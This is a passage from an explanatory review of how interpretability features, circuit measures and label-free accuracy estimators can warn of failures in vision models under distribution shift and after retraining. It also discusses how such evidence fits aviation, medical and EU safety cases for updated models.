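Distribution shift can make old test results obsolete even if nobody retrains the model. The operator then usually has plenty of new images but no labels to score the model with. If certain internal features disappear or change when the model is about to fail, monitoring them could warn the operator without labels. The same warning would be useful after an update, before anyone has tested the new version everywhere it will be used.

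### Finding the corners of a runway

Valentin and colleagues designed such a warning for aircraft landings. Their model receives an image cropped around a runway and locates four points on the runway, such as its corners. Other software compares these points with the runway's known shape to calculate the aircraft's position. From several kilometres away, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide, and an error of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres.

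The model is a small DINOv2 transformer that the researchers fine-tuned on LARDv2, a dataset of runway approaches from four sources: a flight simulator, Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps. It turns each of 256 patches into an embedding $z_p$. For each point $k$, the output layer gives every patch a score $w_k \cdot z_p$. A softmax function converts the scores into weights $\alpha_{pk}$ that add up to one, and the prediction is the weighted average of the patch centres $c_p$:

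$$(\hat u_k, \hat v_k) = \sum_{p} \alpha_{pk}\, c_p$$

If two patches centred 100 and 114 pixels from the left edge get weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the model puts the point at 103.5 pixels. The output layer has only about 1,500 weights, so the model must recognise a runway almost entirely in the patch embeddings. Valentin and colleagues therefore looked for features in those embeddings. They used K-SVD to learn a dictionary of 512 directions that explains over 90% of the variance with at most eight directions per embedding.

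### Content and style

To separate features of the runway from features of the rendering, they measured how evenly each one occurs across the four image sources. If $p_j^s$ is the share of patches from source $s$ in which feature $j$ is active, its coefficient of variation is

$$CV_j = \frac{\text{standard deviation of } p_j^s \text{ over the sources}}{\text{mean of } p_j^s \text{ over the sources}}$$

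Suppose one feature is active in 2.0%, 2.2%, 1.8% and 2.0% of the patches from four image sources. The mean is 2.0% and the standard deviation is 0.14%, so the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.07. Another feature is active in 8% of the flight simulator's patches and nowhere else. Its mean is also 2.0%, but its coefficient is 1.73. The researchers call the half of the dictionary with the lower coefficients "contentful" and the other half "stylistic". In a slightly curated selection, the contentful features responded to threshold markings, tarmac edges and the horizon, and the stylistic features responded to rendering artefacts and textures.

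This split needs no labels and doesn't depend on whether a feature helps the model. However, cutting at the median always classifies half of the features as content, regardless of what the model has learned. A shortcut that all four sources share also counts as content. Valentin and colleagues give clear skies as a possible example. A model that relied on clear skies would pass this check and might then fail on a foggy approach.

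Being content doesn't make a feature specific to runways either. A feature for tarmac edges may respond just as strongly to a motorway.

### A reliance score that misses the difference

The researchers then estimated how much the output layer relies on each feature. If $W$ contains the four lists $w_k$, $d_j$ is the feature's direction and $x_j$ its strength in a patch, the reliance score is

$$r_j = \lVert W d_j \rVert \cdot \text{average of } |x_j|$$

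A feature scores high if the output layer is sensitive to it and it is often or strongly active. Adding up the scores gives the share of reliance that falls on content features. The table compares the fine-tuned model with one of the same architecture that started from random weights. The figures are averages over five seeds.

| Starting weights | Reliance on content | Mean error, training | Mean error, test | Median error, test |
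|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 82% | 1.6 px | 4.4 px | 1.9 px |
| Random | 80% | 1.7 px | 7.4 px | 3.2 px |

Both models fit the training images about equally well, but the one that started from random weights does much worse on the test images. A measure of whether internal features are sound should detect that difference, but the two models' content shares are nearly the same. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the score can't explain the gap.

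Part of the 82% may also come from how the score is calculated. Rare features probably tend to come from one or two sources, so they are classed as style, and they score low because they are rarely active. Repeating the calculation with random output weights would show how much of the 82% remains without any learned preference for content. Raising all patch scores equally also doesn't change the output of a softmax, so a feature with the same strength in every patch could get a high reliance score without moving the predicted point. Ablating features and measuring how far the point moves would avoid both problems, but the researchers leave that for future work.

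### The out-of-model-scope monitor

An image is "out of model scope", in Valentin and colleagues' term, if the model hasn't found the features it needs for its answer. Their runtime monitor averages the patch embeddings, giving the most weight to the patches that determine the predicted points, and breaks the result down into at most eight dictionary features. With $a_j = 1$ for an active feature and 0 otherwise, it calculates the probability that the image is in scope as

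$$\hat p = \sigma\Big(b + \sum_j \beta_j a_j\Big), \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0$$

where $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. The constraints mean that the monitor distrusts an image by default and that every active feature can only increase its trust. Suppose $b = -2$ and an image has three relevant features with weights of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The sum is 1.3, which gives a probability of 79%. If only the last feature is active, the sum is −1.2 and the probability is 23%.

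A penalty on the weights keeps the number of features small. At one setting, the monitor used 34 of the 512 features, 78% of which were content features, and reached an AUC of 0.96 at telling images with a runway from images without one.

The researchers made the images without a runway from the same pictures as the others, moving the crop so that all four corners of the runway lay outside it. The 0.96 therefore measures how well the monitor detects a missing runway, which would be useful if the software that crops the image made a mistake. It doesn't measure whether the monitor detects fog or an unfamiliar camera when the runway is in view. For the motorway, the monitor's design could be a disadvantage, because tarmac edges and painted lines can only raise its score.

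LARDv2 already contains images for a harder test of the monitor. The model's mean error is more than twice its median, which Valentin and colleagues attribute to a minority of images with heavily hidden or partly visible runways. The paper does not compare the monitor's score with the pixel error on those images, so it does not show whether the monitor can detect bad predictions and not only missing runways. It also does not compare the monitor with a simpler one, such as a logistic regression on the raw embedding, to show whether the dictionary helps.

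The researchers also fitted the dictionary to embeddings of the test images, including images on which they later evaluated the monitor. The dictionary doesn't use labels, so this overlap probably inflates the result only a little. But the result doesn't show how well 512 directions would describe an airport that wasn't in the collection.

### The monitor and a retrained model

The paper reports averages over five seeds but doesn't specify whether each seed had its own dictionary. If each did, the small spread shows that the whole procedure gives similar results each time, but not that the monitors use the same features. If the seeds shared a dictionary, the results would be some evidence that the dictionary still works after retraining. Either way, the researchers did not fit a monitor to one model and run it on another, and they list stability across retraining seeds as future work.

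An outdated monitor may not fail safely. If an update turned the 34 features in new directions, the monitor could still record some of them as active by accident, rather than missing them and rejecting good images, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous. This is because the algorithm that breaks down an embedding keeps choosing the best available directions until it has eight, even if all of them fit badly, and the monitor records only whether a feature is active, not how strongly. The same could happen with an unfamiliar scene. Checking how much of the embedding the eight directions leave unexplained would be a sensible addition.

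### A detector that looks for hands

A feature of an object's usual surroundings can cause false positives, as a content feature can. Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) found an example in Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around objects named in a text prompt. Their paper presents *BlueGlass*, a software framework for combining safety tools. In one demonstration, they trained a TopK sparse autoencoder on the detector's activations, each of which belongs to one proposed box. For every feature, they looked at the 64 boxes that activated it most in a set of everyday photographs.

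One feature responded to hands and was often active when the detector reported a knife or a mobile phone, sometimes in pictures where the object was unclear or absent. This suggests that a detector that works well on tidy product photographs might falsely report many phones in a video of people gesturing. Nandigramwar and colleagues didn't test this prediction or check whether removing the feature stopped the detector from reporting phones.

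They also measured the detector's average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false positives, on different datasets. It was 48.5 on the everyday photographs and 23.8 on a driving dataset. No evidence links this drop to the hands feature or any other, and the datasets differ in difficulty and in the objects they label. They could connect the feature analysis to these scores by counting how often each suspicious feature is active in the driving images, and how often the detector is wrong when that feature is active.

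### Predictions from accuracy, agreement and confidence

Engineers can also estimate accuracy under shift from a model's answers alone. The simplest estimate relies on accuracy on the line, a pattern in which models that do better on the original test images also do better on the shifted ones. For many shifts, the relationship is close to a straight line after a transformation:

$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shift}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{test}}) + b$$

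Here $A$ is accuracy and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $a = 1$ and $b = -0.5$, a model with 90% accuracy on the original images should get about 78% on the shifted ones, and one with 95% should get about 87%. Finding $a$ and $b$ this way requires testing a few models on labelled shifted images, but not the newest model. The estimate fails when two models with the same test accuracy respond differently to the shift, as underspecified models can. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of transformer designs, warns that design rules based on accuracy on familiar images may not carry over to shifted ones.

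Agreement between models can replace the labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that the share of images on which two models give the same answer often follows the same line as accuracy. Suppose two models agree on 88% of the original images and 75% of the shifted ones. If $a$ is 1, then $b = -0.5$, and the estimate for a model with 90% test accuracy is again 78%. In practice, estimating both $a$ and $b$ requires several pairs of models.

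Checking whether models agree fails if the shift makes them wrong in the same way. All four classifiers that Neuhaus and colleagues tested mislabelled the same pictures of graffiti as freight cars. An engineer with several versions of one model can easily measure their agreement, but versions trained from the same weights may well share more mistakes than unrelated models do.

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, needs only one model. One chooses a confidence threshold $t$ so that the share of original test images below it equals the model's error rate, and then counts the shifted images above it:

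$$\Pr_{\text{test}}[s(x) < t] = 1 - A_{\text{test}}, \qquad \hat A_{\text{shift}} = \Pr_{\text{shift}}[s(x) \ge t]$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's confidence on image $x$. If the model gets 90% of the test images right, $t$ is the confidence that 10% of them fall below. If 30% of the shifted images fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 70%. A model that confidently labels empty feeders as hummingbirds defeats this method, because those images stay above the threshold.

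*LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026) tracks how the evidence for each class changes from layer to layer in a vision transformer, and uses these changes to predict whether the model's final answer for a given image is correct. The method needs only one run of the model per image and no named features.

### Why CLIP lies above the line

CLIP is a well-known exception to accuracy on the line. Its accuracy on sketches, unusual photographs and other shifted versions of ImageNet is much higher than its ordinary ImageNet accuracy would suggest. A model's effective robustness is the difference between its actual accuracy on shifted data and the accuracy the line predicts. Earlier work traced CLIP's advantage to the variety of its training data, and *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez et al., 2023) examined whether the advantage is also visible in the embeddings.

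They compared 16 robust CLIP image encoders with versions fine-tuned on ImageNet and with less robust models of the same architectures. In most of the robust encoders, a few numbers in the embedding were far larger than the rest. To measure this, they used kurtosis,

$$\text{kurtosis}(h) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left(\frac{h_i - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

where $h$ is an embedding of $d$ numbers with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Numbers from a normal distribution give about 3. If one of 512 numbers dwarfs all the others, the kurtosis approaches 510.

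The models without effective robustness all had a kurtosis of about 3. Two other properties distinguished the groups less clearly. Some non-robust models also had directions that were unusually important for the class scores, and those trained on a small set of captioned ImageNet images also represented many different concepts.

The result most relevant to retraining is that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet lowered both its kurtosis and its robustness. When Crabbé and colleagues mixed the weights from before and after fine-tuning in different proportions, kurtosis closely followed effective robustness. An engineer could therefore calculate the kurtosis of each new version on ordinary, unlabelled photographs and treat a sharp drop as a reason to test that version on photographs from a shifted distribution.

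A model with a low value can still be robust, since the fine-tuned models had lost their outlier features but still had considerable effective robustness. The outliers may simply be a by-product of training on large, varied collections, since it isn't obvious how a few large numbers would help a model recognise a sketch of a dog. Measured robustness also depends on which dataset is treated as familiar. Crabbé and colleagues cite a comparison that used YFCC-15M instead of ImageNet for this purpose, and in which no model was significantly more robust than the others.

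### Circuits and simpler predictors on the same shifts

At least two studies from 2026 have compared circuit-based predictors with the simpler ones on the same shifts. In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned vision transformers from six starting points, ranging from random weights to CLIP. They ran each model on unlabelled images from a new domain, extracted its circuit, and calculated how much it depends on deep layers compared with shallow ones, a measure they call Dependency Depth Bias.

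The supplement to *Inside-Out* gives results for 26 changes of domain. The table shows the average $R^2$ for each dataset. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in performance between models that a predictor explains. The results for Dependency Depth Bias are for the variant based on connections to the output.

| Dataset | Accuracy on familiar images | Average confidence | ATC | Dependency Depth Bias |
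|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue slides from new hospitals) | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras in new locations) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The circuit measure has the best average on all three datasets. Accuracy on familiar images did better in three of the 26 cases, including the change from paintings to photographs (0.976 against 0.957). At one of the hospitals, it explained only 21% of the differences. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) ranged from 0.86 for paintings to photographs to 0.01 for one pair of wildlife cameras.

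These results probably overstate somewhat how well the circuit measure performs. The measure has a setting that determines which layers count as deep, and the researchers recommend the value that gives the best correlation with accuracy on the shifted images. For one variant, $R^2$ is 0.75 at the recommended value but only 0.47 and 0.49 at the neighbouring ones. A stricter test would be to choose the setting on PACS and then apply it unchanged to the wildlife cameras.

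The models also differ far more than two versions of one product would. On PACS, those that started from random weights averaged 20% accuracy on the new domains, while those that started from CLIP averaged about 70%. A predictor can get a high $R^2$ by separating these two groups and still be useless for choosing between an old version at 82% and a new one at 83%.

Peng and colleagues' second measure, the Circuit Shift Score, is closer to a warning for a model already in use. It compares the circuit on familiar images with the circuit on new ones, and a large difference predicts a loss of accuracy. They report that it correlates with accuracy 34.1% better than existing methods on average. But on PACS, the nine sets of new images were random thirds of three domains, so they amount to little more than three independent tests. Żukowska and colleagues also found that some of the difference between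 two circuits comes from the choice of images. Anani and colleagues' certified circuits might reduce this noise.

For a batch of 32 images, running the model took 0.12 seconds and extracting a circuit took 1.6 seconds. Extraction is fast enough for a nightly check but would add a lot of computation if run on every camera frame.

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, try to rank models without any images from the new domain. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution.) They extract a circuit for each class in each of several training domains. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one domain and the circuit for class $j$ in another, and $c$ is the number of classes, their Circuit Alignment Score is

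$$\text{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} S_{ij}$$

Suppose the circuits for dogs in photographs and in paintings have a similarity of 0.8, and the circuits for horses have a similarity of 0.7. The similarities between dog and horse circuits are 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the average similarity within classes minus the average between classes, which is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.5. It falls if a class's circuit changes between domains or if two classes come to share a circuit. High similarity between the circuits of two particular classes, such as dogs and horses, might also predict which false positives to expect. Comparing these similarities with the number of dogs that the model labels as horses would test this directly.

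The next table shows how well each method's ranking of models matched their accuracy on the held-out domain, where 1 is a perfect match. The last three rows cover only vision transformers.

| Method | Images needed from the new domain | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | Unlabelled | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Agreement between models | Unlabelled | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy on the training domains | None | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
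| Circuit Alignment Score | None | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Circuit Alignment Score | None | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| Dependency Depth Bias | Unlabelled | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Circuit Shift Score | Unlabelled, plus calibration data | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

The circuit methods lead on all three datasets, although Dependency Depth Bias barely beats ordinary accuracy on DomainNet. The practical advantage can be small. On the cartoon domain of PACS, a tester who evaluated the 48 models in order of alignment score would find the best one within five tries, compared with seven in order of accuracy on the training domains and 18 in order of ATC.

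Banerjee and colleagues describe their method as working from the weights alone, but it needs images from the training domains and some additional training to extract the circuits. With only one training domain, the correlation falls to between 0.39 and 0.52. Their mathematical guarantee covers only the claim that the ranking by alignment score settles as one averages over more domains. They assume that this ranking matches the ranking by accuracy, and support the assumption with the experiments above. A footnote gives a public repository as the source of the true accuracies, while the text describes measuring them on the trained models, so it is unclear whether the accuracies and the circuits belong to the same models, as they must for the comparison to be meaningful.

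The size of the shift may determine which kind of predictor works better. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) ranks models that answer questions about images by how much they rely on particular cues and how much those cues have changed. Some of its tests include questions about an object only when the picture also contains at least two things that usually appear with it. Reliance on cues ranked the models correctly when the estimated shift was above about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their ordinary error rate ranked them correctly when the shift was small. Overestimating every part of the shift by 0.1 doubled the loss from picking the wrong model, so the estimate has to be reasonably accurate.

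### Warning signs that are not causes

An internal pattern can predict failure without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on artificial tasks. Several rules fitted the familiar inputs perfectly but gave different answers on unfamiliar ones. The researchers could use a model's attention patterns on familiar inputs to predict which rule it would follow on unfamiliar ones. But when they ablated these patterns, they found that some suppressed the rule whose use they had predicted.

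The circuits in *Inside-Out* may be useful in a similar way, because they are only moderately faithful. On ImageNet, their average deviation from perfect faithfulness was 0.33. The average was 0.73 for random circuits and 0.10 for the best method, which was too slow for the study.

An operator may need only a reliable correlation to know when to distrust a fixed model. The correlation is less dependable after retraining, because it may come from the particular data and training method used for the earlier models. To check whether it still holds for a new version, engineers need labelled images from the shifted setting, and they can use those images to measure the new version's accuracy directly.

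## What mechanistic evidence can contribute to a safety case for an updated model

Engineers can test a new version directly on labelled images, and the strength of that evidence depends largely on how many images they have. The safety case for the bird classifier included a claim of fewer than one false positive in 1,000 photographs, based on a test in which the classifier produced no false positives on 3,000 photographs without a hummingbird.

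If the true false-positive rate is $p$ and the $n$ photographs are independent, the probability of a clean test is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 3,000 photographs and no false positives, the bound is 0.1%. One false positive raises it to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%. The bound assumes the photographs are independent, and 3,000 frames from one garden camera are much weaker evidence than one photograph from each of 3,000 gardens.

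Repeated retraining can weaken the bound. Suppose a team trains 20 candidate versions, each with a true false-positive rate of 0.1%, and tests each on 3,000 fresh photographs. Each version has a 5% chance of passing with no false positives, so there is a 64% chance that at least one version passes. If the team releases a version that passes and reports only that test, the result no longer supports 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%.

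Aviation has a far stricter target, which Valentin and colleagues give as no more than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour for large passenger aircraft. This isn't directly comparable with an error rate per photograph, because a camera may take thousands of pictures in an hour and other instruments may catch a wrong answer before it causes harm. But the same bound applies to flight hours, so demonstrating $10^{-9}$ by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. The world's airlines make about 40 million flights a year. If the average flight lasted two hours, the test would take more than 37 years of global traffic, and it would have to start again after the next retraining.

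*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when tested. With a neural network, engineers choose the data and the training method but not the resulting computation. Mechanistic evidence is one way to find out what that computation is.

### What regulators ask for when a model changes

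The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 as non-binding guidance. One part sets out which assurance objectives engineers have to meet again when they reuse a model under changed conditions, and where they may take credit for earlier work.

| Assurance work | New installation | New application | New development environment | New onboard computer |
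|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and labelling data | Repeat | Repeat | Credit | Credit |
| Most of the work on training and verifying the model | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Credit |
| Choosing explainability methods | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Credit |
| Confidence estimates and runtime monitoring | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |

None of the table's four columns covers a model that has only been retrained on more photographs. The closest column is for a new installation, where EASA expects new data to cover the changed operating conditions. An engineer who follows the table after such a change keeps little of the old evidence about the trained model.

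EASA comes closest to asking for internal evidence in the row on explainability. Developers have to identify who needs explanations of the model and why. The purposes EASA lists include detecting residual bias and showing the absence of unintended behaviour, which would include a reliance on feeders. Developers then choose and document suitable methods. EASA's examples for convolutional networks include visualising filters and finding the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, but also heatmaps of individual pictures. A developer could therefore meet the objective without tracing any mechanism, even though Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps did not reliably reveal shortcuts the tester didn't already suspect.

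Valentin and colleagues base their case for monitoring internal features on a different objective, which says that an AI system should build its own "situation representation". They equate this representation with the network's internal features. EASA defines it as the machine equivalent of situation awareness, which combines information about the environment, the system and the human user to predict what will happen next. The objective applies only to systems that collaborate with people, such as a virtual co-pilot. A network that finds four points on a runway in a single image has no information about the pilot and doesn't predict what will happen next, so the objective supports their runway monitor less directly than they suggest.

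The aviation rules are still changing. EASA (2026) has released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds more autonomous systems and further AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August 2026. It also proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in a November 2025 notice. A second notice was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA (2026) warns in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates. It suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers edge cases and how they will detect a loss of performance in use.

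The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a medical device, and the maker can then release updates that follow the plan without a new application. The plan describes the intended modifications, their benefits and risks, and the procedure for making and testing them. This procedure covers data, retraining, performance tests with acceptance criteria, and the release of the update. Under the FDA's final guidance of December 2024, the evidence for an update is mainly its measured performance, and the maker doesn't have to show which internal features the new model uses. But the maker could include such a check in the plan. For example, the plan for a skin-lesion classifier built on CLIP could require a test with misleading text after every update.

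The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's main requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider then needs a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in advance don't count as substantial. The Act requires documentation of the system's design, data and tests, but not evidence about the features or circuits inside the trained network. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

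Aircraft are a special case because, under Article 108, the Act's technical requirements apply to them through aviation law. EASA has proposed specifications in response. The rule on substantial modification is in a different part of the Act, so what an airline's supplier has to do after retraining will depend mainly on EASA.

### Rebuilding the safety case at every update

These rules are hard to follow by hand if a team retrains every week. Continuous assurance means rebuilding the safety case automatically whenever a component changes. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) describes one design, in which each piece of evidence becomes a machine-readable record of the property tested, the measure, the result and the conditions, with a link to the test log. The record also includes a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short code that changes if even one weight does, so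 a test result for the old model can't be mistaken for evidence about the new one.

The records form a graph that shows which claims depend on which evidence. When a component changes, the software finds everything that depends on it and repeats only the affected checks. A deployment rule then determines whether the update can be released. Monitoring continues after release, and the software can restore the previous version if performance falls too far.

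Zhao illustrates this with invented figures for a chatbot. The team adds 2,000 documents that are 80% accurate to 8,000 that are 95% accurate, and the software calculates the new accuracy as the weighted average, 92%. Later, the chatbot's error rate in use rises from 2% to 5%. This exceeds the 3% at which the software alerts an engineer and the 4% at which it restores the previous version.

The weighted average works because the old documents stay the same when new ones arrive. Retraining can change a neural network's existing weights, and there is no comparable formula for calculating a retrained classifier's false-positive rate from the old one's. Repeating only the affected checks saves little work after full fine-tuning, because nearly every claim depends on the changed weights. It saves more when only the output layer is replaced, because a dictionary for the frozen embedding remains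 valid and only the class weights need rechecking.

An automatic rule can also check only for the hazards that somebody has put into it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They think a safety case should accompany a system from early development until its retirement, and that a search for new hazards should inform it throughout. Zhao accepts that some judgements can't be automated and suggests adding signed expert reviews as a condition for release.

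### An update check for the hummingbird classifier

Suppose engineers have fine-tuned the hummingbird classifier on new photographs. These include many red flowers without birds but no empty feeders. In the old model, a typical feeder added 4.0 points to the hummingbird score. The safety case for the new version could contain the following claims, each with a result that would count against it.

| Claim about the new model | Evidence | What would count against it | Does it require the model's internals? |
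|---|---|---|---|
| False positives occur in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary garden photographs without a hummingbird | A test on 3,000 fresh photographs | One or more false positives | No |
| The update caused no more negative flips than retraining on the old data would | Flips after the update, compared with flips after a second run on the old data | Clearly more flips, or many in one class | No |
| Feeders add less to the hummingbird score than before | Several measurements in each model | Overlapping results for the two models | Partly |
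| The model labels fewer than 1% of empty feeders as hummingbirds | A test on 300 fresh photographs of feeders | One or more false positives | No, once somebody suspects feeders |
| The strongest new cues don't cause false positives on their own | A list of the largest contributions, then photographs of each cue without a bird | A cue that does cause them | Yes, for the list |

In this invented case, the first two checks go well. The classifier makes no mistakes on the 3,000 photographs, few of which show a feeder. Negative flips make up 3.1% of the labelled test images, compared with 2.9% for a second run on the old data.

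For the third check, the engineer finds the feeder direction again in each model, because it may no longer point the same way. The engineer repeats this with five samples of photographs to see how much the method's results vary. The old model gives between 3.7 and 4.3 points, and the new one between 1.8 and 2.4, so the drop is larger than the noise. If the new results had ranged from 3.5 to 4.1, the engineer couldn't have claimed a change.

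The engineer can estimate the same contribution without access to the activations by editing the feeder out of each picture and measuring how far the hummingbird score falls. The edit may change other parts of the picture, so agreement between the two methods would be more convincing than either result alone.

A typical feeder now adds 2.1 points and loses to a rival class that scores 3.2. But red flowers still add 1.3 points, so a feeder surrounded by them would score 3.4, enough to beat the rival. Before running the fourth check, the engineer predicts in writing that false positives will occur mainly in the 40 of the 300 photographs that show both a feeder and red flowers.

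Suppose the model labels seven of the 300 photographs as hummingbirds, and six of the seven contain red flowers. The prediction was right, and the claim of fewer than 1% has failed. The engineers can keep the old version, or add photographs of feeders among flowers to the training data and retrain. If they retrain, they need new photographs for the next test, because they can't reuse the ones the model was trained on.

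If the seven errors had been spread evenly across pictures with and without flowers, the claim would still have failed, but the interpretation of the mechanism would also have been wrong or incomplete. The engineers should then remove that interpretation from the safety case. In both cases, the test results on the photographs determine whether the claim holds. A mechanistic interpretation can be a good reason to test more or delay a release, but not to excuse a failed test.

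Ordinary testing can't easily replace the fifth check. That check might turn up garden hoses, which nobody had thought to photograph. Calculating the effect of a new output layer before any test also requires access to the model's internals.

EASA's suggestions for AI-based tools fit this division of work. EASA writes that a tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without verifying it this way, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. If engineers use a sparse dictionary only to suggest photographs, testing the model on those photographs provides the verification. If they skip the feeder test because the dictionary no longer shows a feeder, they are relying on the dictionary and would have to show how often it misses a feature that is there. This would be difficult at present because dictionaries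 vary so much between seeds.

### The dispute over interpretability as safety evidence

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the most direct attack on the whole approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that researchers want to reduce a model whose weights may fill terabytes to an explanation that a person can keep in mind, perhaps a paragraph long. So much compression has to leave out the long tail of unusual cases, which are often the ones that cause accidents.

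Hendrycks and Hiscott also consider the field's record poor. One of their examples is a study in which heatmaps barely changed when researchers replaced the weights in some of a model's layers with random values. Another is a months-long analysis of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The components it identified performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Retraining is usually a much larger change. They also cite Google DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

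The argument from compression is strong against claims of completeness, such as "the new model has no other harmful cues". It is weaker against the claim that feeders are a risk, because that claim doesn't require explaining the rest of the model and anyone can check it with photographs. An empty feeder is itself an unusual case, and Neuhaus and colleagues found it by examining the model's internals.

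Hendrycks and Hiscott also accept some use of model internals. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns across many units instead of tracing individual neurons and circuits. A feeder direction in an embedding is such a pattern, so their objection probably wouldn't rule out the part of the update check that uses it. The objection applies more strongly to circuit comparisons.

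*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) argues that audits and certification need causal evidence about what happens inside a model, because its outputs can look acceptable for the wrong reasons. It proposes that certifiers repeat standard interventions on each new version to confirm that its circuits still behave consistently. The paper focuses on language models, but the proposal would also apply to vision models.

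However, consistency may not be worth certifying. In Lim and colleagues' test on photographs of cars, CLIP's features hardly changed, but accuracy still fell on the classes left out of training. A change in mechanism can also be an improvement, as when a hummingbird classifier stops relying on feeders. A certifier would learn more by checking whether each known hazard now has a smaller or larger effect on the model's answers.

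Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge the risk of "explanation theater", in which a convincing account of a model fails under scrutiny but still gives auditors false confidence. They also concede that several explanations may fit the same behaviour and that the work requires a lot of computing power and expert time. In response, they propose testing explanations by intervention and developing common benchmarks.

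How much a clean reading should reassure anyone depends on how often a bad model would produce one. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{safe} \mid \text{clean})}{P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{clean})} = \frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{unsafe})} \times \frac{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{clean} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose the other evidence makes an engineer 80% sure that an update is safe (odds of 4 to 1). If 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones pass the internal check, a pass raises the odds to 38 to 1, or about 97%. If 80% of unsafe models pass too, the odds rise only to 4.75 to 1, or about 83%.

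In the runway study, Valentin and colleagues' more accurate and less accurate models relied on content features to almost the same extent. This is consistent with their view that such reliance is necessary but not sufficient. But if good and bad models pass a check equally often, passing it is no evidence that a model is good or bad. Researchers could measure how often bad models pass by planting flaws in models and running the check on them.

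Whether training a dictionary is worth the effort depends on what the engineers already know. If they already suspect that feeders are a problem, training one to test for them would be a waste. If nobody suspects feeders yet, the effort should be compared with what it would take to find the problem by chance. Neuhaus and colleagues' search took less than a minute of a labeller's time per class.

Timing also matters, because engineers who learn about the feeder while still choosing the training data can add photographs of empty feeders, retrain, and test the result on new photographs. The safety case then records the hazard, the decision that addressed it, and the evidence that the decision worked, which is close to what Feakins and colleagues recommend. If someone adds a picture of features working as intended after the release date is fixed, that would be an example of paper safety.
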